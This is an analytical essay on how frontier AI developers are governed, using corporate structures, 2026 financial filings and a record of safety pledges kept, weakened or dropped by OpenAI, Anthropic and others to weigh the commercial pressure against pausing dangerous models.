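Several people who left OpenAI have founded competitors, and none of them put a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021 and set up a PBC, later adding the trust. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 as a for-profit company. It promised to build nothing but safe superintelligence and said its business model would shield it from short-term commercial pressure. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined.

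Money is the most obvious reason. Altman said in 2025 that it would "maybe be easier" for OpenAI to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune. A start-up that has to buy computing power before it has a product can't easily risk putting investors off.

OpenAI also became a nonprofit before its founders knew what the work would cost, and it could not easily stop being one because two attorneys general had a say in what happened to the charity's assets. A founder who had watched this might reasonably choose a legal form that is easier to revise. That flexibility would appeal both to a sincere founder who expected to make mistakes and to one who planned to drop the mission later, so choosing it is little evidence of the founder's sincerity or insincerity.

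The events of November 2023 probably mattered too. Murati served briefly as interim chief executive, and Fan and Nguyen list Murati among those who signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. That experience would have given Murati good reason to avoid a board that could dismiss the founder overnight. Fried and Reiter draw a similar lesson for investors, arguing that guardians whom nobody can remove may do too much as well as too little. They expect any future company with guardians to let shareholders dismiss them by a large majority.

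Another, less flattering explanation is that people who found AI companies because they distrust the existing ones tend to trust their own judgment. They see an outside guardian as one more person who might get the decision wrong.

### The arrangements side by side

According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the table shows the structure in its new charter. "Ordinary company" means that directors may give up profit only if they can defend the decision as good for shareholders in the long run, which they can usually do easily.

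| Developer | Who elects the directors | May profit be set aside? | Who can stop a release | Who can undo the arrangement | Public use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, and on safety only the mission counts | Chief executive; the Foundation's safety committee; the board | The Foundation's board, within limits agreed with two attorneys general | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he soon returned |
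| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the rest | Yes, directors balance it with the mission | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board; the trust in one special case | Apparently the founders together with employees | The trust has elected directors, often late |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with extra votes for its founders | Ordinary company | Launch Review forum; senior management; Alphabet's board | Alphabet | Alphabet ended the independence talks in 2021 |
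| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Ordinary company, since 2024 | Musk and managers under him; SpaceX's board | Musk | xAI dropped its benefit status in 2024 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Ordinary company | Senior executives; the board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's votes have defeated proposals to end his extra voting power |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, none of them dominant | Ordinary company | Senior executives; the board | The board and management | No prominent clash over AI |

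Every board in the table has the legal power to stop a dangerous model, but the companies differ in whose support directors need to keep their seats if they use that power. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a majority of the directors can keep their seats even if they anger investors. At SpaceX and Meta, they can do so only if the founder agrees.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Such a committee would ensure that some directors received safety reports and had to discuss them, which would be useful at a company where nobody outside management has a defined role in a release. It would do much less to make those directors independent, since at SpaceX, for example, Musk would in effect choose the committee's members.

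The table probably makes OpenAI and Anthropic look better governed than they are, because regulators and a stock market listing forced them to disclose much of their paperwork. Google's internal reviews may be stricter than its single paragraph suggests, and OpenAI's safety committee may approve everything it reviews. Documents also leave out informal power, such as a chief executive's influence over staff, which decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

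A comparison of six companies cannot separate the effect of a company's governance structure from the effect of the people who chose it. If Anthropic turned out to be more cautious than Meta, its trust might be responsible, but founders cautious enough to create a trust might have behaved the same way without one.

### Whether a founder can do a guardian's job

A founder who holds most of the votes can refuse profit more easily than any trustee. Musk or Zuckerberg could cancel a lucrative model, and no investor could remove them for it. They would not need to win four board votes or persuade staff who might quit. If the founder is careful, trustees add little and may do harm.

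A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Let *p* be the chance that the founder would hold back a dangerous model, and *r* the chance that guardians would stop it if the founder did not. Let *h* be the chance that guardians undo a careful founder's restraint, for instance by starting a fight that leaves someone more reckless in charge. The model stays unreleased with probability *p* without guardians and *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r* with them, so guardians help only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *ph*.

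As an illustration, suppose *p* is 90%, *r* is 20% and *h* is 5%, with *r* low because guardians depend on the staff for information. The founder alone holds the model back 90% of the time, compared with 87.5% with guardians, so the guardians make restraint slightly less likely. If a careful founder has a 10% chance each year of becoming careless, *p* falls to about 66% after three years, and the guardians then raise the chance of restraint to about 69%.

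So a plain founder-controlled company can be as safe as one with guardians, or safer, if the founder is careful and stays careful. But outsiders can't observe *p*, and majority control, like the Class F share at Anthropic, reveals very little about it. A founder also has far more to lose from caution than a trustee who owns no shares. SpaceX's first day of trading made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Bloomberg, and most of a fortune like that depends on the share price. If such a founder gave up a large profit for safety, that would be strong evidence of intent, because the money would be largely the founder's own.

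Succession is another weakness of founder control. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that SpaceX's super-voting shares have no expiry date and lose their extra votes only when they change hands, so Musk could stay in charge indefinitely. A sale may be worse for safety, because once enough of those shares had lost their extra votes, control would pass to ordinary shareholders, who never promised to put anything ahead of profit.

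## Financial filings: how large the commercial pressure is

In the earlier model, *g* was the amount a company gains by breaking a safety promise, and its value of 100 was arbitrary. Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments now allow a rough estimate of *g* in dollars. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it tells investors and what they pass on to reporters.

### Revenue, losses and cash

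Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blames mainly on two expenses. It spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and took $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

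Anthropic then raised far more than it had lost. Anthropic (2026) reports that its November listing brought in $91.6 billion before fees. The company also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies that make chips or rent out computing power, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

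| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Latest fundraising | $117.6 billion in November 2026 | Up to $30 billion, of which $11 billion had arrived by early November |
| Valuation | About $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in the current round |
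| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Altman's estimate in November 2025 |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts all sales cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Altman's estimate is also a year old and much less precise than a figure in a prospectus.

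Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand before the listing at $131 billion. OpenAI has not published its cash balance.

### What a three-month delay would cost

If Anthropic's board had held back a model over the summer of 2026 and the delay had wiped out all of the third quarter's growth, revenue would have stayed at about $11.6 billion and the company would have given up $5.4 billion. The forgone revenue would have been about $5.2 billion under the preliminary figures that Mowshowitz used, which were revenue of $16.8 billion after 45% growth.

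A loss of $5.4 billion is about 4% of the $131 billion Anthropic had before the listing, and about 2% of the total including the money from the listing. Most of the lost revenue would reduce Anthropic's earnings, because it would still have to pay for most of its computing power. Even so, the company could absorb many losses of this size.

If existing customers keep spending what they spent before, the revenue lost in that quarter is at most the $5.4 billion. Some of the growth would have happened without a new model. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Many were presumably making more use of models already on sale.

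The company could lose much more in later quarters. If the delay set the whole business back by three months and growth continued at 47%, revenue would fall $7.9 billion short in the next quarter and $11.6 billion short in the one after. The total over three quarters would be about $25 billion. Growth that fast cannot last long, so the real gap would probably be smaller, but customers who had moved to a rival might never come back.

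Sharma wants boards to do a similar calculation before every launch. The finance chief would model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers and what would happen to staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board's right to halt a release has little practical value.

OpenAI would probably find such a delay harder to afford. The same method gives a smaller loss of about $3.3 billion, but OpenAI already loses far more than that each quarter and depends on investors to cover it. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes its current round as a bridge to a listing. The full $30 billion would cover less than nine months of operating losses at the latest rate, although operating losses differ from cash spending. OpenAI's directors have the stricter legal duty,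 since they may consider only the mission in safety decisions, but Anthropic's directors have much more money to act on theirs.

### Computing contracts that assume growth

Anthropic could easily afford to release one model late, but probably not to go a long period without growth. Its $895.4 billion of commitments, which run over about two decades, equal roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total.

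Anthropic must make some of these payments even if it leaves the computers idle. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum spending of $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. The minimum for Google, through July 2033, has since risen to $121.3 billion. Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, except that it can also end the agreement for some Microsoft capacity if Microsoft never delivers it.

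Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or about $9.3 billion over a three-month delay. From early 2027, it can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a competitor, can also cancel, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing power at short notice.

If Anthropic delayed a new model, it could still use this capacity to serve existing models, test the new one or do safety research. But that work brings in less money than a popular new product, and the contracts only make commercial sense if revenue keeps growing for years. Directors who approve these contracts make it harder for a later board to slow down.

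### Who would press for a release

Shareholders would probably notice a delay more in the share price than in the accounts. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If news of a delay lowered that by 5%, shareholders would lose about $88 billion on paper, or 16 times the lost revenue in the example. Public investors cannot remove Anthropic's directors, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre.

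Google's interests are mixed because it is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and rival. *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026), from 中财网, another Chinese financial site, values the stake held by Google's parent company at about $189 billion. That stake would lose value if Anthropic faltered. But Google would still collect Anthropic's minimum payments during a delay, and its own Gemini models might win some of Anthropic's customers.

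Google has also promised Anthropic money that depends on Anthropic's revenue. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion through December 2030 if it meets revenue targets for the preceding twelve months and conditions under certain computing contracts. Google can defer the money tied to the revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion.

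This gives Anthropic a reason to keep selling, though perhaps a modest one. Anthropic earned more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so losing $5.4 billion would lower a twelve-month total by 16% at most. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but they are redacted in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. Even if Google deferred the full $20 billion, Anthropic would still have the proceeds of its listing.

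Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, which becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic would probably still get the money if its board held back a finished model, but might not if the board slowed the building of data centres.

Suppliers have other ways to apply pressure. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The firms that rent Anthropic its computers therefore also control much of its access to customers. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt, so Anthropic keeps more cash now but depends more on future sales.

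Employees paid in shares also lose money when a release is delayed. OpenAI's share-based pay in one quarter was $2.6 billion, about 25% of its revenue, and in 2023 its staff helped reverse a board decision by threatening to leave. But wealth can also make employees more independent, because someone whose shares are already worth millions can afford to resign over an unsafe release. Anthropic's $2 billion in charges for matching employee donations suggests that some of its staff are giving a lot away. Anthropic's employees lose their special voting shares if they join a rival, but those shares have no financial value.

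Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each. Delaying a new model would not normally interrupt the service these customers already pay for. A delay becomes a contractual problem if the sales team has promised them the model by a certain date. A board can prevent this by forbidding such promises until testing is finished.

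Rivals are probably the strongest source of pressure, because they can take customers while a board deliberates. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes much of this to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, according to Nolan. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from weaker models, since no company can keep more than doubling its sales every three months. But a board considering a delay would have seen how quickly growth can slow.

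Landymore recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort". OpenAI began showing adverts in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. Adverts are not a safety issue in the sense used here, but the reversal suggests that a company with losses this large will reconsider things its leaders had said they were reluctant to do.

### What Anthropic told investors about its mission

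On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It also reminds them of the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, which is weaker than a promise to put the mission first. According to Sharma, the original prospectus also says that safety assessments may lead Anthropic to delay or withhold a model.

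Such warnings are weak evidence of intent, because companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits. But the warnings do slightly reduce the legal risk of withholding a model, because investors who bought shares after reading that the company might do so will find it harder to claim that it misled them if it does.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have gone further, and criticises the prospectus for downplaying both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects the whole industry to act together. Its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. The November amendment adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI,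 which Rijo says would trigger extra safety rules. Success at this plan would therefore also make the safety policy more demanding.

Other critics, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". She asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' guardrails if they faced stronger competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

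That leeway can also protect directors who put the mission above price, as in *Drakes Landing*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts this with Twitter, an ordinary corporation. He says its directors would have breached their duties by rejecting Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Existing companies are little help in predicting what Anthropic's directors will do, because the listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and don't face comparable competition.

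### Whether directors have refused an investment

These accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances record no investment, funding round or computing contract that directors refused or changed for safety reasons. This is weak evidence that directors never did so, since companies rarely announce the deals they turn down and board minutes are private. But these deals currently provide no public example to support the argument that safety-minded directors restrain investment.

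The closest known case was a decision by Anthropic's management. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of its shares for national security reasons. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states after all, because it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their capital. The refusal was probably sincere, but Anthropic needed much less money at the time.

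Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News. At the first day's closing price, 5% of the company was worth about $88 billion, many times the revenue it would lose from a three-month delay. This is a real sacrifice by shareholders if Anthropic keeps the pledge. But it is stronger evidence of generosity than of caution, because the fund will be worth most if Anthropic grows as fast as possible.

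Directors who want to slow a company down would have the most influence before it signs its computing contracts. Outsiders mostly watch the release decision, when the safety team has a finished model and specific test results to argue about. By then the company has borrowed against future sales and promised its suppliers years of payments. If an approval rule covers only releases, directors may make those earlier commitments without ever asking the safety team about the consequences.

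## The record of safety pledges kept, weakened and dropped

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of *g*, the amount a company gains by breaking a safety promise. AI developers have publicly broken or withdrawn several of the promises they have made since 2023, and these cases give some idea of *k*, the penalty for breaking one.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limitations, and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents the companies had published by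 the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

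A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company that guards its model weights well has a reason not to explain how. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they surely would have done so anyway to sell the models.

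The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Perhaps the companies that already meant to comply signed first, as screening would predict. But the first group also included most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that month that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Mistral missed the deadline but still raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and by mid-2026 it had yet to publish a framework.

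### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than formal pledges. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
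|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute does not publish their individual marks. The institute also campaigns for restrictions on AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

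The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding is more solid than the index's grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, which led to some dissent among Google DeepMind's employees but opened a new market.

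### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. OpenAI's high score for the White House pledges did not depend on this promise, though it was one of the company's best known. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI its mark for advancing safety research, but the mark was yes-or-no and did not measure how much computing power the researchers received.

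OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was unusually specific, but it had no timetable and no outsider could check it. It was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never given it anything close to 20%. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who went to work for Anthropic, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

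This is probably the most serious visible consequence a developer has faced for failing to keep a safety pledge. But the pledge may explain only part of it, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier and had other reasons to leave. Investors seem not to have minded much, since they valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, up from about $86 billion at the start of the year.

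### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual document on a model's testing and limits, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

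Researchers can still examine the company's reasoning in a late report, but nobody can use it to object before the release. Politicians and researchers complained, but there is no sign that customers left or that a regulator fined the companies as a result.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic later dropped this pledge, but it had loosened some of the policy's details first. According to its changelog, the March 2025 version ended a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. The 14 May version removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of the company's stronger security standard. Eight days later, Anthropic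 applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic justified the May change by saying that the main danger at that level was that many people might use an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it just as the original requirement was about to become expensive, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

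On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended the general pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

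Pledges to pause now depend largely on what rivals do. Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, but the term covers only those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The promise applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

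Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably when a company would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it could consider a pause and then decide against it.

Mowshowitz goes too far in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when he concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". The two conditional promises remain, as do firm ones about procedure, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic gave up something valuable. While it treated breaking its policy as damaging to itself, its staff and other companies had some reason to believe that it would stop.

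Anthropic has kept some of the promises that replaced the pledge. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October, almost three months early, it also met a goal for finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Such goals are useful, but Anthropic chose them to be achievable and judged this result itself. A company that cared mainly about revenue could have met the same goal without giving up a product.

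Anthropic's board, which must approve any new version of the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, did not prevent the change. Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new version as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of board seats in February, so the decision does not show what a board with such a majority would have done.

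Dropping the pledge did not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. Its revenue grew by 144% in the quarter after the change. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B-, although one reviewer said that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic may also have lost goodwill, which is harder to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies, though dropping the pledge is probably only one cause.

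### OpenAI's two frameworks

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker in several ways:

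| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a Critical threshold | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | Not given this responsibility |
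| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

OpenAI did not withdraw the older framework, and it followed part of it. When its Astra model approached a Critical level in cybersecurity in summer 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing. But it had also said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, so that safeguards would be ready. By September it had classified Astra as Critical and restarted its largest training run without completing the update. It announced safeguards for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights, but Not For Private Gain describes them as improvised.

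Here OpenAI broke its word by revising too slowly. It probably lost time by pausing some work, but missing the update brought only criticism from an advocacy group and no penalty that outsiders could see.

### What the law adds to the penalty

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law and report on each new frontier model by the day it releases the model. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI earned that much every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would not make it keep an expensive promise. An official finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt the company more, especially while it was preparing to sell shares.

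The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, so breaking it can cause them legal problems under the Act.

Both sets of rules punish a company much more for breaking a promise than for making a weaker one. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main penalty for weakening a promise is therefore still bad press.

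Some evidence suggests that companies responded by promising less in the documents that regulators can enforce. OpenAI left its promise to stop development out of its new framework. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began with models that OpenAI was testing internally, a use that the new framework largely leaves out. Anthropic handles SB 53 compliance in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically violate the law. Meta refused to sign the European code, citing legal uncertainty, though the Act still applies to the company.

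A lawyer would give a sincere company the same advice, because a promise that can lead to a fine has to be precise, and the law requires less than the companies' own policies do. The laws also seem to have improved what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Meta and xAI, issued fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Overall, the laws may have led careless companies to promise more, but they may not cover the most ambitious promises of careful companies.

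Enforcement has had few public tests. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claims, and the paper reports no penalty.

### Whether revising a policy breaks a promise

Anthropic says that it always intended its policy to be a "living document". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* also allows for changes, stating that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" provided that they publish their reasons. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, but Anthropic did publish its reasons, so a critic would struggle to show a clear breach.

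Some revisions follow from experience. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the gap between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced teams to run tests when they could have been improving them. Keeping a bad test just to honor a promise would not make a company any safer.

The end of the pause pledge is harder to defend in this way, because Anthropic changed its mind about competition. It did not say it had found pausing unnecessary or ineffective against the dangers of its own models, and it admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Competition was not new in 2026 either. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so at the start.

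The original pledge was not entirely unconditional. A note in the second version of the policy, from 2024, already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 policy goes further, replacing the general promise to stop with one that applies only in exceptional cases.

A revision is more believable if it comes before the old rule starts to cost the company money, and if the company's revisions sometimes make the rules stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its largest change, in February 2026, removed the promise that could have cost it the most. In April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which limits management a little. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance see the full reports, and now promises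 them to at least 200 employees.

Developers could make revisions easier to trust by delaying when they take effect. If a weaker rule took effect only six months after its announcement, a company could not use it to release a model that was already waiting. The company could still correct mistakes, but it would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for six months.

### Offers that depend on rivals

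In 2026 developers began offering to restrain themselves if their competitors did too. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on identical, verifiable terms. None of the three companies committed to going first, and the offers did not define what would start or end a pause.

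On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

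Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay within the agreed limit while building a model much more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

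Such offers are weak evidence of intent, because a company that makes one will probably never have to act on it. In the earlier screening example, a promise cost a commercial company 25 on average and brought a benefit of 10. If the promise applies only when all rivals agree, and the chance of that is one in 20, the average cost falls to 1.25, so every company gains by making the promise.

But a conditional promise may be easier to keep than a unilateral one if the condition is ever met. A company that stops at the same time as its rivals does not lose customers to them, so its directors would find it easier to approve a pause. The company could also gain a great deal by secretly carrying on, so the agreement would depend on inspections. Companies can show that they want such an agreement by, for instance, letting inspectors in early or supporting laws that would bind them. Kaplan's figures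 are a small step of this kind. However, the Future of Life Institute found that the public positions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on legislation did not match their leaders' statements about safety.

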